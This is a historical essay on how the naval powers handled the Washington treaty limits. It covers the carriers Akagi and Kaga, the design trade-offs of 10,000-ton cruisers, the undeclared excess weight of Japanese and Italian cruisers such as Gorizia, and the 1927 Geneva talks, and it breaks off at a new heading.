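
### Akagi and Kaga

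Japan first chose two unfinished battlecruisers, *Akagi* and *Amagi*, to convert into aircraft carriers. An earthquake wrecked *Amagi*'s hull in September 1923, so the navy replaced her with *Kaga*, a battleship it had been due to scrap. Japan declared *Akagi* and *Kaga* at 26,900 tons each.

*Akagi* was heavier than that. Naval Aviation News puts her at over 30,000 tons standard when completed. Figures in Rikukaigun's *Akagi aircraft carrier* point the same way. They give her 33,821 tons in trial condition and a capacity of 6,000 tons of oil and coal. If she carried two-thirds of her fuel on trial, as was usual in the Japanese navy, then:

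33,821 − 4,000 = 29,821 tons, including some reserve feed water

That is nearly 3,000 tons above the declared figure. The evidence for *Kaga* is weaker. Her loaded weight was almost the same, at 33,693 tons, but according to published figures she carried much more fuel, so the same calculation puts her at about 27,200 tons.

Japan could have legally declared *Akagi* at 30,000 tons under the same 33,000-ton exception that the Americans used, but the false figure left more tonnage for other carriers. Japan was allowed 81,000 tons for all its carriers, and declaring 53,800 for *Akagi* and *Kaga* together left 27,200, enough for another full-sized ship. If both really weighed 30,000 tons, only 21,000 remained. The difference of about 6,000 tons is roughly what the United States gained from its reading of the treaty. Japan's next carrier, the small *Ryujo*, was meant to stay under 10,000 tons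 so that it would not count toward the total.

The lower figure also affected the gun limit. *Akagi* and *Kaga* each had ten 7.9-inch guns. The treaty allowed ten guns of that size on a carrier of up to 27,000 tons but only eight on a larger one, so *Akagi*, at her true weight, had two more than the treaty allowed.

Japan later went much further with *Kaga*. By June 1935, eighteen months before the treaty expired, it had given her new engines, a longer flight deck, larger hangars and another set of bulges. These changes brought her to 38,200 tons, which was 11,300 tons above her declared weight and 5,200 above the limit for any carrier. *Akagi*'s rebuilding took her to 36,500 tons, but the yard finished the work in 1938, after the treaty had expired.

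## The 10,000-ton cruisers, 1922–1930

The treaty barred most of its five signatories from beginning new battleships until 1931. All five could begin cruisers whenever their parliaments funded them, and they were soon building them up to the treaty's limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns.

### How the ceiling became the standard size

Cruisers from just before the treaty were much smaller. Japan's *Kuma* class displaced 5,100 tons and carried 5.5-inch guns, according to the American Division of Naval Intelligence's recognition sheet *Kuma Class* (1942). The American *Omaha* class displaced 7,050 tons and had 6-inch guns. France's first post-war cruisers, the *Duguay-Trouin* class begun in 1922, displaced 7,249 tons and had 6.1-inch guns. British light cruisers averaged 4,300 tons, and only the *Hawkins* class came close to 10,000.

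In the autumn of 1924 Britain, Japan and France each laid down their first cruisers of the maximum size. Italy followed in 1925 and the United States in October 1926. By the end of 1930 the five navies had laid down 44 of these ships, counted here by the tonnage their governments declared:

| | Ships | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (including two for Australia) | 13 | *Kent* 7, *London* 4, *Norfolk* 2 |
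| United States | 11 | *Pensacola* 2, *Northampton* 6, *Portland* 2, *New Orleans* 1 |
| Japan | 8 | *Myoko* 4, *Takao* 4 |
| France | 6 | *Duquesne* 2, *Suffren* 4 |
| Italy | 6 | *Trento* 2, *Zara* 3, *Bolzano* 1 |

Only six cruisers with guns of about 8 inches were smaller than the 10,000-ton type. Four were Japanese ships of about 7,100 tons. The other two, the British *York* and *Exeter*, displaced a little over 8,000 tons and had six guns instead of eight.

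Navies built cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit mainly because the treaty set no total tonnage for them, so building a smaller ship saved money but no allowance. Cruisers also often worked alone, whereas battleships normally fought in a line. A lone cruiser that met a stronger, equally fast enemy on a trade route could neither win nor escape.

Navies with 10,000-ton cruisers also had little to fear from slightly larger ones. A 15,000-ton cruiser would have been ideal for hunting them, but the treaty would have counted it as a capital ship. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) pointed out that, apart from a new German type, only battlecruisers could hunt 10,000-ton cruisers, and the world had only seven.

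The gun limit became a standard for similar reasons. An 8-inch shell weighs about 2.4 times as much as a 6-inch shell. Frederic Dreyer, a British gunnery officer who reviewed foreign cruiser plans after the war, thought that no 6-inch cruiser could effectively fight an 8-inch one. A 6-inch gun could reach 20,000 yards, but at that distance its crew could not see the splashes well enough to correct their aim. Dreyer's views come from Norman Friedman's *British Cruisers*, as quoted on an alternate-history forum.

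The U.S. Naval Institute article disagreed, arguing that a 6-inch cruiser could fire two to three times as many shells a minute as an 8-inch cruiser with the same number of guns, which roughly cancels the difference in shell weight. It argued that the smaller ship should win if she could get close enough for her shells to penetrate. That is reasonable for a short-range fight, but the 8-inch ship could start hitting her as she approached.

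### Dividing up 10,000 tons

The *Myoko* class shows how tight the limit was. Fighting Ships of the World's *NACHI heavy cruisers (1928-1929)* gives these ships 2,052 metric tons of armour and engines of 130,000 horsepower. The other weights below are rough estimates based on typical figures for machinery and turrets of the period.

| Part of the ship | Long tons | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Armour | 2,020 | Published weight, converted |
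| Machinery | 2,610 | 130,000 horsepower at about 45 pounds each |
| Guns and ammunition | 1,100 | Five twin turrets of about 160 tons, plus shells, charges and smaller guns |
| Equipment, crew and stores | 600 | Estimate |
| Hull and fittings | 3,670 | What remains of 10,000 tons |

These figures give the hull 37 per cent of the weight, which is very little. For comparison, Warshipsresearch's *Design of an American scout cruiser dated April 1915* (2024) gives a partial weight breakdown for a 13,750-ton ship that the US Navy never built, with 45 per cent for the hull, 26 per cent for machinery and only 6 per cent for protection.

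Japanese designers saved some hull weight by making armour plates part of the ship's structure, but *Myoko* still came out at 10,980 tons. About half of the excess came from torpedo tubes and anti-aircraft guns that the naval staff added after the design was complete.

To see what a change would cost in armour, it helps to weigh the belt, the strip of vertical armour along each side. *Myoko*'s belt was 102 millimetres (4 inches) thick. It was 3.5 metres high for 82.6 metres beside the engines, and 2 metres high for another 40.6 metres beside the magazines. Steel weighs 7.85 metric tons per cubic metre, so the belt on both sides weighed:

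2 × (82.6 × 3.5 + 40.6 × 2.0) × 0.102 × 7.85 = 593 metric tons, or 584 long tons

A sixth turret and its ammunition would have added about 195 tons. If the designers had taken all of that weight out of the belt, its thickness would have dropped from 4 inches to about 2.7.

Two more knots would have cost more than twice as much. With power rising as the cube of speed, she would have needed:

130,000 × (37.5 ÷ 35.5)³ = 153,000 horsepower

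At 45 pounds per horsepower, the machinery for the extra 23,000 horsepower would have weighed about 470 tons. That would have reduced the armor belt to about 0.8 inches, too thin to stop much more than splinters.

American design studies from early 1921 provide a check on these sums. Shipscribe's *Cruiser Preliminary Design Drawings* lists nine of them, with weights in "normal" tons, which include some fuel. Two sketches of 7 January 1921 have the same eight guns in the same arrangement. The 33-knot ship displaces 10,250 tons and the 35-knot ship 10,750, so the extra two knots required 500 more tons.

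A turret appears to add more weight in the American studies than in the estimate for *Myoko*. A design of February 1921 had four twin turrets and displaced 12,000 tons. An alternative from March had three and displaced 11,250 tons, at the same speed of 34.5 knots. If nothing else changed between them, the fourth turret added 750 tons. That is plausible, because a turret also needs a magazine, armour around the magazine and a longer hull.

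The 12,000-ton design was well armoured, but Shipscribe records that the navy considered it too large to afford. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Preliminary Design Plan for a "10000 Ton Scout" Cruiser, Scheme "b"* describes a cheaper version with the same guns and speed but much less armour. It was 35 feet shorter and displaced 10,000 tons, so the armour and the extra hull and power needed to carry it had accounted for about 2,000 tons.

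### Five answers to the same limit

| | Main guns | Horsepower | Speed (knots) | Belt armour | True standard displacement (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kent* (Britain) | 8 × 8-inch | 80,000 | 31.5 | 1-inch plating, with up to 4.4 inches around the magazines | 9,850 |
| *Pensacola* (United States) | 10 × 8-inch | 107,000 | 32.5 | 2.5 to 4 inches | 9,100 |
| *Duquesne* (France) | 8 × 8-inch | 118,000 | 34 | None, with 1.2 inches around the magazines | 10,000 |
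| *Trento* (Italy) | 8 × 8-inch | 150,000 | 35.6 on trials, 31 in service | 2.8 inches | About 10,300 |
| *Myoko* (Japan) | 10 × 7.9-inch | 130,000 | 35.5 | 4 inches | 10,980 |

The British wanted a ship that could patrol distant trade routes in any weather. *Kent* was 630 feet long with high sides, which helped her speed and her behaviour in heavy seas. According to *Allied Warships*, an online register, her designers prioritised guns and speed and chose a protective deck over side armour. Her nominal speed was the lowest of the five, but ships of her class carried the most fuel. Her sister *Suffolk* could hold about 3,400 tons of oil, against 2,470 for *Myoko* and 1,842 for *Duquesne*.

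France and Italy built for the Mediterranean, where distances were short and speed let a captain choose whether to fight. The French *Duquesne* had almost no armour, only thin boxes around her magazines. The Italian *Trento* had a thin armour belt and nearly twice *Kent*'s engine power. She was faster on trials than in service, where she made only about 31 knots, no more than *Kent*'s design speed.

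The Italian navy was divided over whether to favour speed or armour. Its next class, the *Zara*s, had less powerful engines, of 95,000 horsepower, and a 5.9-inch belt, the thickest on any of these ships, but they displaced more than 11,300 tons, well over the limit. The faction that preferred speed then got *Bolzano*, which returned to 150,000 horsepower and a 2.8-inch belt. The *Zara*s suggest that a cruiser with eight 8-inch guns, a speed above 30 knots and armour to match her guns needed more than 10,000 tons.

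Japan tried to combine firepower, speed and protection in *Myoko*. She had more guns than the European ships, was faster than *Kent* or *Pensacola* and had the thickest full belt of the five. Her first design had four turrets and eight torpedo tubes. The head of the navy's technical department insisted on a fifth turret and stronger protection against torpedoes, and gave up the tubes to get them. The naval staff then had twelve tubes installed. To keep to the limit, Japan would have had to make at least one of these choices differently.

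None of the five ships could count on keeping out 8-inch shells. Dreyer had expected this because he thought armour against 7.5-inch or 8-inch guns would weigh too much. Scientific American's *The Treaty Cruiser* (1926) asked whether a type with "High Speed and Heavy Battery Offset By Poor Protection" was worthwhile. The U.S. Naval Institute writer was harsher, calling the ships hybrids that could neither catch a 33-knot light cruiser nor survive against battleships. They seemed most useful for protecting trade against smaller cruisers and for attacking aircraft carriers, most of which they outgunned.

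### Why *Pensacola* was 900 tons too light

The US Navy initially asked for more than it could fit within the tonnage limit. Shipscribe's *Light Cruiser ... "Sketch A"* describes a design from November 1923 with twelve 8-inch guns, a speed of 34 knots and no armour except light plating on the conning tower, the protected position for steering in battle. Even with so little armour, the design was too heavy and too expensive.

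The designers then gave up one feature at a time. By January 1925 they had a design that kept the twelve guns but sacrificed a knot of speed to allow for light armour, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Light Cruiser ... Design # 5*. Other versions had eight or nine guns. In April they arrived at ten guns and 32.5 knots, the combination used in *Pensacola* and *Salt Lake City*.

After all this effort to get under 10,000 tons, *Pensacola* displaced only 9,100. Part of the saving came from welding, which avoids the overlapping plates and heavy fastenings of a riveted hull. The rest probably came from caution, as with *Nelson*. An overweight ship would break the treaty, while the only penalty for an underweight one was having less armour than she could have carried. Anyone estimating the weight of a pump or a gun mounting therefore had good reason to guess high, and the excess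 accumulated over hundreds of estimates.

*Pensacola* could have used the spare 900 tons for armor, since it was about one and a half times the weight of *Myoko*'s whole belt. According to History of War's *Pensacola Class Cruisers*, an 8-inch shell could pierce her belt at up to 24,000 yards, and the deck over her magazines was vulnerable at 16,000 yards and more so at longer ranges. So she was apparently not safe from another treaty cruiser at any range, and sailors called ships like her "tin clads".

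She was also top-heavy because her heavier triple turrets stood above the lighter twin ones, an arrangement that allowed a slimmer hull. She rolled badly until shipyards altered her in the 1930s.

The navy learned of the spare weight too late to use it in its next class. Yards laid down all six *Northampton*s in 1928, but neither *Pensacola* nor her sister entered service until the winter of 1929–30. The new ships had nine guns in three triple turrets and an extra deck forward to keep them drier in rough seas. Fandom's *Northampton class cruiser* lists them at 9,050 tons, even lighter than *Pensacola*. Together, the eight American ships were about 7,500 tons below the limit, an average of more than 900 tons each.

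The later classes used the spare tonnage mostly for protection. The two *Portland*s had thicker armour around their magazines, but History of War still groups them with the thinly protected ships and treats the *New Orleans* class as the first real attempt at improvement. The *New Orleans* ships displaced close to 10,000 tons and had a belt up to 5 inches thick, on a shorter hull that left less length to armour. They kept nine guns and nearly the same speed. By then American designers could estimate weights well enough to use almost the whole allowance without going over it.

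### Did the treaty make cruisers bigger?

Stephen Roskill, a historian of the Royal Navy, held that the treaty made cruisers larger. The U.S. Naval Institute article had made much the same argument in 1931, saying that experience in the war had favoured fast light cruisers with 6-inch guns, but that the treaty had instead produced "a type no navy could subsequently afford to be without". Navies wanted these ships because they were the largest allowed and because other navies had them. In this view, the delegates had not realised that navies would treat the maximum as a target.

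The main objection is that the US Navy already wanted large cruisers, and the design studies support this. Shipscribe lists three designs from October 1919 with seven or eight 8-inch guns, a speed of 36 knots and a displacement of 10,000 tons. The studies from January to March 1921 also have 8-inch guns and range from 8,250 to 12,000 tons. All of these designs predate Hughes's invitation to the conference.

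The navy wanted to build such ships as well as design them. Friedman recounts that in January 1920 the American admiral Henry Mayo told Dreyer that nothing smaller than 10,000 tons could carry enough fuel to be useful in the Pacific. That year the General Board recommended building thirty 8-inch cruisers of that size in three years. The government was unenthusiastic, and a reduced plan for five ships failed in 1921. The reason for wanting large ships outlasted the treaty. The U.S. Naval Institute writer, who disliked treaty cruisers, still thought that America needed ships of 9,000 tons or more, while Britain could manage with 6,500, because America lacked a chain of fuelling bases.

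These early tonnages are in normal tons, while the treaty's limit is in standard tons. The treaty designs of early 1925 displaced 11,410 normal tons. If the designers were aiming for 10,000 standard tons, normal displacement was about 1,400 tons higher than standard. A 10,000-ton design from 1919 would then be about 8,600 standard tons, and the 12,000-ton design from 1921 about 10,600. So the treaty allowed a somewhat larger cruiser than most of the American studies, but ruled out the largest.

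Design studies are also weak evidence of what a country will build. In 1915 the US Navy drew up 31 scout cruiser designs, most of them over 10,000 tons and some with 14-inch or 16-inch guns, but then built the 7,050-ton *Omaha*s. The United States was the first of the five treaty powers to want a 10,000-ton cruiser, but Congress refused large cruisers in 1921, and the country was the last to lay one down, two years after Britain, Japan and France.

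The case for the treaty's influence is stronger elsewhere, especially in Japan. Japanese cruisers grew from 5,100 tons in the *Kuma* class to about 7,100 in the *Furutaka* class, which Japan had announced before the conference, and then, after the treaty, to a declared 10,000 in the *Myoko* class. Japan might have kept building larger cruisers without the treaty, especially if the United States built 10,000-ton ships, but no American cruisers of that size existed yet.

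Before the treaty, British officers disagreed about how large new cruisers should be. Dreyer set out five possible cruisers, from 7,500 tons with four 8-inch guns to 10,000 tons with eight. He preferred a 7,500-ton ship, because Britain needed many cruisers and because a large British cruiser might lead other countries to build even larger ones. He thought the *Hawkins* class had already had this effect. But his superiors asked for studies of a 33-knot ship of 10,000 tons and another of up to 15,000 tons with 10-inch guns. The navy's chief designer replied that the two ships would need about 12,500 and 19,000 tons.

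The British government also helped set the ceiling at 10,000 tons. DesRosiers (1966), in *The Royal Navy, 1922-1930*, quotes a cable from Lloyd George telling Balfour to insist on "absolute freedom" over the number and character of ships under "say 10,000 tons". Lloyd George was willing to let the talks collapse over this. Britain got the freedom he wanted, but the same terms applied to every navy whose cruisers might threaten British trade.

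Before the conference, Admiral Grasset of France had argued for 10,000-ton ships with 7-inch or 8-inch guns. The Versailles settlement limited new German armoured ships to 10,000 tons, and he thought France should have something better. Yet the first cruisers France began, in 1922, were the much smaller *Duguay-Trouin*s.

Cruisers had been growing for decades. U.S. Naval Institute (1939) compared two American cruisers named *Detroit*. The old one carried ten 5-inch guns on 2,089 tons, and her successor, an *Omaha*-class ship, carried ten 6-inch guns on 7,050 tons. It also argued that treaty cruisers' armour compared better with that of earlier cruisers than critics claimed.

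Roskill's claim therefore seems right about timing and about how alike the ships became, but too strong if it means that nobody would have built a 10,000-ton cruiser without the treaty. Without it, the navies would probably have built a range of sizes, with American ships near the top and many British and French ones near 7,500 tons. Because the treaty set a public maximum, each naval staff could assume that its rivals would build to it. Britain, Japan and France all began 10,000-ton ships within a few months of one another, before any of them could have seen a finished foreign one.

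The limit also kept cruisers from growing further. American officers had wanted 12,000 tons, British ones had asked about 15,000, and Italy and Japan secretly exceeded 10,000. After the restrictions lapsed, the United States built the *Cleveland* class of light cruisers, which had 6-inch guns but, according to History of War, were 2,000 tons heavier than *Pensacola*.

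## Overweight cruisers in Japan and Italy, and what other navies knew

Japan and Italy declared their large cruisers at 10,000 tons each, but all four classes examined here were heavier. The heaviest ship, the Italian *Gorizia*, displaced 11,712 tons by the treaty's measure, about 2,600 tons more than the American *Pensacola*. The excess made each of these cruisers an undeclared capital ship under the treaty, and Japan began all eight of its own during the pause in capital ship building.

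### Declared and true weights

Published weights for these ships range from 10,000 to more than 14,000 tons, mostly because they are for different loads. Standard displacement leaves out fuel and reserve feed water, full load includes both, and Japanese trial weights fall in between.

| Class | Declared standard tons | True standard tons | Excess | Heavier published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
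| *Myoko* (Japan, 4 ships) | 10,000 | 10,980 | 10% | About 13,000, probably with fuel |
| *Takao* (Japan, 4 ships) | 10,000 | About 11,350 (estimate) | 13–14% | About 13,000, probably with fuel |
| *Trento* (Italy, 2 ships) | 10,000 | About 10,300 | 3% | 13,326 at full load |
| *Zara* (Italy, 4 ships) | 10,000 | 11,326 to 11,712 | 13–17% | 13,944 to 14,330 at full load |

The two sets of figures for the *Zara*s agree. Full load is 2,618 tons above standard for both the lightest and heaviest ships, and the ships carried 2,300 to 2,400 tons of oil in addition to reserve feed water.

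The Japanese figures are harder to reconcile. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, writes that both Japanese classes "reportedly" displaced some 3,000 tons more than declared, without giving the load. For *Myoko* that is three times the excess in the table. But she could carry 2,470 tons of oil, so with two-thirds of it aboard she would have weighed:

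10,980 + (2,470 × 2/3) = about 12,630 tons

Hall's figure therefore looks like a trial weight, or possibly the ships' weight after they were rebuilt. If it is a trial weight, and the *Takao*s carried about as much oil as *Myoko*, their standard displacement was roughly 13,000 − 1,650 = 11,350 tons. That estimate starts from a rounded number and could be wrong by several hundred tons.

### Italy planned its excess

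The Italian navy knew before it ordered the *Zara*s that they would break the limit. While yards were still building the *Trento*s, some senior officers began to doubt ships that gave up so much armour for speed. They asked for a cruiser with the same eight 8-inch guns, a speed of at least 32 knots and a belt 200 millimetres (7.9 inches) thick. The designers soon found they could not fit all this into 10,000 tons.

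The naval command let the designers exceed the limit but told them to save weight wherever they could. They cut the belt to 150 millimetres (5.9 inches), left out the torpedo tubes, and used lighter engines driving two propellers instead of four. They also replaced the high continuous deck of the *Trento*s with a short raised section at the bow, which saved some hundreds of tons but made the ships less seaworthy. The design was still about 1,500 tons over the limit, and the finished ships exceeded it by 1,326 to 1,712 tons, so very little of the excess came from weight added during construction.

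The *Trento*s are a different case. An excess of 300 tons is small enough to have come from ordinary errors in estimating weights.

Italy arguably had a legal way to build the *Zara*s. The treaty allowed it to begin some new capital ships in 1927 and 1929, and to divide its capital-ship tonnage among smaller vessels. If Italy had declared the four *Zara*s as capital ships, they would have used about 46,000 of its 175,000 tons, more than a full-sized battleship would have. By declaring them at 10,000 tons each, it kept that tonnage free.

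### Japan's excess grew in stages

The naval staff's late additions of torpedo tubes and anti-aircraft guns account for about half of *Myoko*'s excess weight. The rest, nearly 500 tons, was about 5 per cent of the ship's displacement, an error small enough to have happened without deliberate cheating. American designers made a larger error with *Pensacola*, which came out 900 tons under the same limit.

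Japan laid down the first *Takao*s in 1927, before it had completed a *Myoko* that it could weigh. Its designers may therefore have underestimated weights as they had for the *Myoko*s, much as the Americans left tonnage unused in *Pensacola* and again in the *Northampton*s.

Hall treats both classes as deliberate evasion and describes a Japanese policy of building to the limits and bending them where the navy could get away with it. That fits the torpedo tubes, which the staff added to a ship with no weight to spare, but it is less certain that the other 500 tons were deliberate. Even if part of the excess began as a mistake, a navy learns a ship's true weight when she is finished, so Japan knew the figure was false when it went on declaring 10,000 tons. Japan's later *Mogami* class, which Naval Gazing calls probably the worst offender against the tonnage limit, dates from after 1930.

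A generous reading of the treaty could not have covered excesses this large. A reader's comment under the Naval Gazing article alleges that the US Navy reclassified half the ammunition storage of one cruiser class as "emergency reserves" to keep it out of the tonnage. The *Zara*s give an idea of what such a trick was worth. Each carried 157 shells for each of her eight guns, and a shell weighed 276 pounds:

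157 × 8 × 276 ÷ 2,240 = 155 tons

Leaving out half the shells would have saved 77 tons, or somewhat more with their propellant, against an excess of 1,712 tons in *Gorizia*.

### What the extra weight bought

*Zara* had about three times as much armour as *Trento*. Besides the belt, she had a 70-millimetre main deck and a thinner deck above it to set off shells before they reached the main one. The turrets and the armoured tubes beneath them had 150 millimetres of armour, and armoured walls of 90 to 120 millimetres closed the ends of the protected section. No navy built a better-protected cruiser until the American *Des Moines* class, begun in 1945.

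Some of the weight for this came from smaller engines. *Zara* had 95,000 horsepower and *Trento* 150,000. At 45 pounds per horsepower, the rough figure used for *Myoko*, the difference is:

55,000 × 45 ÷ 2,240 = about 1,100 tons

*Gorizia* was about 1,400 tons heavier than *Trento*, and its smaller engines saved further weight. Together these gave around 2,500 tons for extra armour and the hull to carry it, more than half of it from the higher displacement. The smaller engines made little difference to speed in service, where both classes reached about 31 knots.

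Thinning the belt would not have brought *Gorizia* within the treaty's 10,000-ton limit. *Myoko*'s 102-millimetre belt weighed about 584 tons, and a belt of the same area at *Gorizia*'s 150 millimetres would weigh about 860. Even without a belt, *Gorizia* would have displaced about 10,850 tons. To meet the limit, her designers would have had to remove a turret or accept much thinner armour throughout the ship.

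Brian Sullivan, writing in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), considers 10,000 tons too small for eight or nine 8-inch guns with adequate armour and speed. He adds that Italy could trade range for guns, armour and speed, since its navy expected to fight in the Mediterranean. But standard displacement excluded fuel, so carrying less fuel saved only the weight of the extra hull needed to hold it. The *Zara*s carried nearly as much oil as *Myoko*.

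Their armour was rarely tested in the war against the opponents it was meant for. In March 1941, off Cape Matapan in Greece, three British battleships caught *Zara* and *Fiume* at close range at night and wrecked both with 15-inch shells, which the cruisers' 5.9-inch belts could not stop.

### Why outsiders could not see it

Take a cruiser 600 feet long and 62 feet wide, whose underwater hull fills 52 per cent of the box formed by her length, beam and draught. At 10,000 tons her draught is:

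10,000 × 35 ÷ (600 × 62 × 0.52) = 18.1 feet

Suppose she is really 1,400 tons heavier. The extra weight pushes her deeper, and what matters now is the area of the hull at the waterline, which on such a ship is about 70 per cent of length times beam:

600 × 62 × 0.70 ÷ 35 = 744 tons for each foot of draught

1,400 ÷ 744 = 1.9 feet

A 14 per cent violation therefore adds less than two feet to the draught. Misstating the length or beam would be riskier, because neither changes with the load and a foreign officer can estimate both from photographs or from a nearby quay. Draught changes every day at sea. Burning 2,300 tons of oil would raise this hull by about three feet, so an overweight cruiser with nearly empty tanks could float higher than one within the treaty limit that had just refuelled.

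An American recognition sheet shows how little the dimensions alone could settle. In June 1943, when Italy and the United States had been at war for eighteen months, the Division of Naval Intelligence (1943) still listed the Italian cruiser *Bolzano* at 10,000 tons standard. The sheet gives a waterline length of 637.5 feet, a beam of 67.6 feet and a maximum draught of 20.75 feet. Maximum draught implies a loaded ship, so an estimate of her standard displacement has to subtract fuel and feed water, here taken as 2,600 tons from the *Zara*s:

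| Assumed block coefficient | Loaded displacement | Estimated standard displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12,800 tons | 10,200 tons |
| 0.55 | 14,100 tons | 11,500 tons |

Both coefficients are plausible for a cruiser. With the lower one, *Bolzano* is barely over the limit, and with the higher one she is nearly as far over it as *Gorizia*. An analyst would have needed her hull plans to choose between them.

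The sheet is weak evidence of what intelligence officers privately believed, because it was meant to help lookouts and airmen identify ships. But the declared tonnage was clearly still in official use, and navies between the wars do not seem to have worried much about such figures. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, naval officers rarely complained that they lacked the information to judge compliance, except over Japan's Pacific islands. This may only be because they had no reason to suspect the cruisers.

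### *Gorizia* at Gibraltar, August 1936

*Gorizia* had been appearing in public for years before anyone is known to have discovered that she exceeded the treaty's tonnage limit. She entered service in December 1931, took part in fleet reviews, and in 1934 called at Berbera in British Somaliland. In late July 1936, soon after the Spanish Civil War began, Italy sent her to Gijón in northern Spain to evacuate Italian citizens. She took them to France and went on to Kiel for a naval review and the Olympic sailing events, where the British cruiser *Neptune* was also present.

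She left Kiel on 19 August and stopped at Tangier five days later. On the night she sailed again, a tank of seaplane petrol near her bow exploded. Last Stand on Zombie Island, a naval-history blog, places the accident off Spain during the evacuation, but according to the ship's recorded movements, it happened after she returned from Germany. She went back to Tangier and on 25 August reached Gibraltar, where she entered a British dry dock for temporary repairs.

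British officials examined her there and concluded that she was well over 10,000 tons. The blog credits dockyard workers and naval personnel with the discovery and says they reported it, but does not give their estimate of her weight.

Putting a ship in dry dock gives outsiders much of the information they need to estimate her weight. The dockyard has to know her draught before she enters, and once the water is out, anyone can see the shape of her hull. After a petrol explosion, her crew also have to tell the yard how much fuel is aboard so that repairs can be done safely. On a hull of *Gorizia*'s size, an inch of draught represents about 66 tons. If the British read her draught to within three inches and knew her load to within 100 tons, they could have estimated her weight to within about 300 tons. Floodwater from the damage would have made the estimate less exact, but an excess of 1,700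 tons would still have been noticeable.

The repairs took until 9 September. *Gorizia* then sailed to La Spezia for permanent work, and by late November she was fit to appear in another naval review. The British government made no formal complaint. The blog adds that Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, never raised the matter with Rome, but it cites no British document, so the government's reasons have to be inferred.

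The most likely reason is that the treaty was due to expire on 31 December, less than four months after *Gorizia* left Gibraltar. Britain's only remedy for a violation was to treat itself as free of the limits, and it would be free of them in January anyway.

It was also a bad time for a dispute with Italy. Sullivan argues in Goldstein and Maurer that Mussolini had just bluffed Britain out of a naval confrontation while Italy was conquering Ethiopia in 1935–36. Hall stresses that Britain's main route to India and the Far East ran through the Mediterranean, and that a conflict there would have tied down ships Britain might need against Japan or Germany. With civil war in Spain threatening to draw in other powers, Britain had little to gain from protesting about a five-year-old cruiser.

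### What inspection would have changed

Inspectors with access to each finished ship, her plans and her fuel tanks would almost certainly have found the *Zara*s and both Japanese classes overweight. They would have been less certain to catch the *Trento*s, because an excess of 3 per cent could fall within measurement error. Any workable system would have needed a stated tolerance, which might also have helped navies that complied, such as the American one, by making it safer to design closer to the limit.

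The larger effect of inspection would have been on decisions made before construction. Italy's naval command could approve a design it knew to be illegal because no foreigner had a right to weigh the finished ships. If it had expected inspection, it would have had to accept a weaker ship or count the *Zara*s as capital ships. Japan's naval staff would have had a reason to omit *Myoko*'s torpedo tubes or fifth turret.

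Even if inspectors had found a violation, governments would still have had to decide how to respond. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency describes the same problem with the commissions that supervised German disarmament after 1919. They could establish that Germany had broken the rules but could not make it comply. The last resort was to occupy German territory. Some Allied governments, Britain in particular, thought this too drastic for the offences, and they increasingly ignored the sanctions. Under the naval treaty, the injured powers could release themselves from the limits, but that meant returning to the arms race they had signed the treaty to stop.

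The violations hardly justified that. By the figures above, the fourteen Japanese and Italian ships were over the limit by a total of about 16,000 tons, less than the weight of two more cruisers. If inspectors had found *Gorizia* overweight in 1931, with five years of the treaty left, the other powers could at least have demanded that Italy count her honestly or remove some weight. France had the most reason to press the point, because Italy had designed its fleet mainly to fight the French.

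Accurate measurements can also correct exaggerated fears. The same agency found that French intelligence consistently overestimated Germany's violations, which made France less willing to revise the peace terms. A navy that suspected cheating but had no measurements could have imagined far worse than a cruiser 17 per cent overweight.

Later writers disagreed about how much supervision matters. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, Ernest May recalls that Harold and Margaret Sprout's 1940 history of the conference drew the lesson that states should check one another's performance and rely as little as possible on good will. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency found no meaningful relationship between supervision and compliance. Its evidence included the contrast between Germany, which broke its obligations under inspection, and the naval powers, which seemed to have kept theirs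 without it. The overweight cruisers undermine that contrast because they show that Japan and Italy also broke their obligations.

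## The London limits of 1930 and the ships designed around them

By 1927 the five navies were building 10,000-ton cruisers with no limit on their number, and President Coolidge invited the other four powers to Geneva to set one. France and Italy declined. American, British and Japanese delegates met from 20 June to 4 August but did not agree on a treaty. In London in 1930, the same three countries agreed on separate totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and their designers began working out the best ship each new clause allowed.

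### Why Geneva failed

Britain wanted many small cruisers, and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. According to Fanning (1994), in *Peace And Disarmament*, the Americans first proposed a cruiser total of 250,000 to 300,000 tons for each country, and later refused to go above 400,000. Their navy hoped for twenty-five 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns, partly because it needed long range and partly because of British liners. Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, notes that Britain had five times as many large merchant ships suitable for conversion to cruisers as the United States. A liner could carry 6-inch guns but not 8-inch ones, so limiting new cruisers to 6-inch guns would have made armed liners more useful.

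The British asked for seventy cruisers. Fifteen would have 8-inch guns, and the other fifty-five would have 6-inch guns, with new ships of this type limited to 7,500 tons. Admiral Jellicoe, who had commanded the British battle fleet in the war, explained the number to the conference:

15 battleships, with five cruisers for every three = 25 cruisers with the fleet

70 − 25 = 45 for protecting trade, of which 12 would be refitting or refuelling

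80,000 miles of sea routes ÷ 33 cruisers = one for about every 2,400 miles

Jellicoe also admitted that the navy could not stop every raider. Fanning concludes that Jellicoe's calculation proved the opposite of what he intended, since by this reasoning no number of cruisers would be enough.

A single tonnage limit could not satisfy both demands. If Britain had accepted 400,000 tons and used 150,000 of them for its fifteen large cruisers, the other fifty-five would have averaged about 4,500 tons, roughly the size of its wartime light cruisers. Under the same limit, the United States could have built all twenty-five of its large ships, kept its ten *Omaha*s and still had almost 80,000 tons left. British delegates said they needed about 600,000 tons. Both governments said they accepted parity, but the Americans meant equal tonnage, and many in London thought the United States did not need an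 equal fleet.

Britain and Japan then worked out a compromise that set a combined total for cruisers and destroyers and limited Britain and the United States to twelve large cruisers each. The Americans rejected it. American shipbuilders had also sent a lobbyist, William Shearer, who spent the summer giving reporters anti-British material, but Fanning finds that he made little difference.

Fanning puts more weight on the lack of political will. Harding had badly wanted an agreement in 1921, while Coolidge would accept one only if it came easily, and in 1927 both governments let their admirals lead. The Americans also had less to trade. At Washington they could offer to scrap a fleet of half-built battleships, but by the summer of 1927 they had laid down only two large cruisers. The technical committee did agree to limit destroyers to 1,500 tons, with a minority allowed up to 1,850, and the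 1930 treaty used the same figures.

### The yardstick

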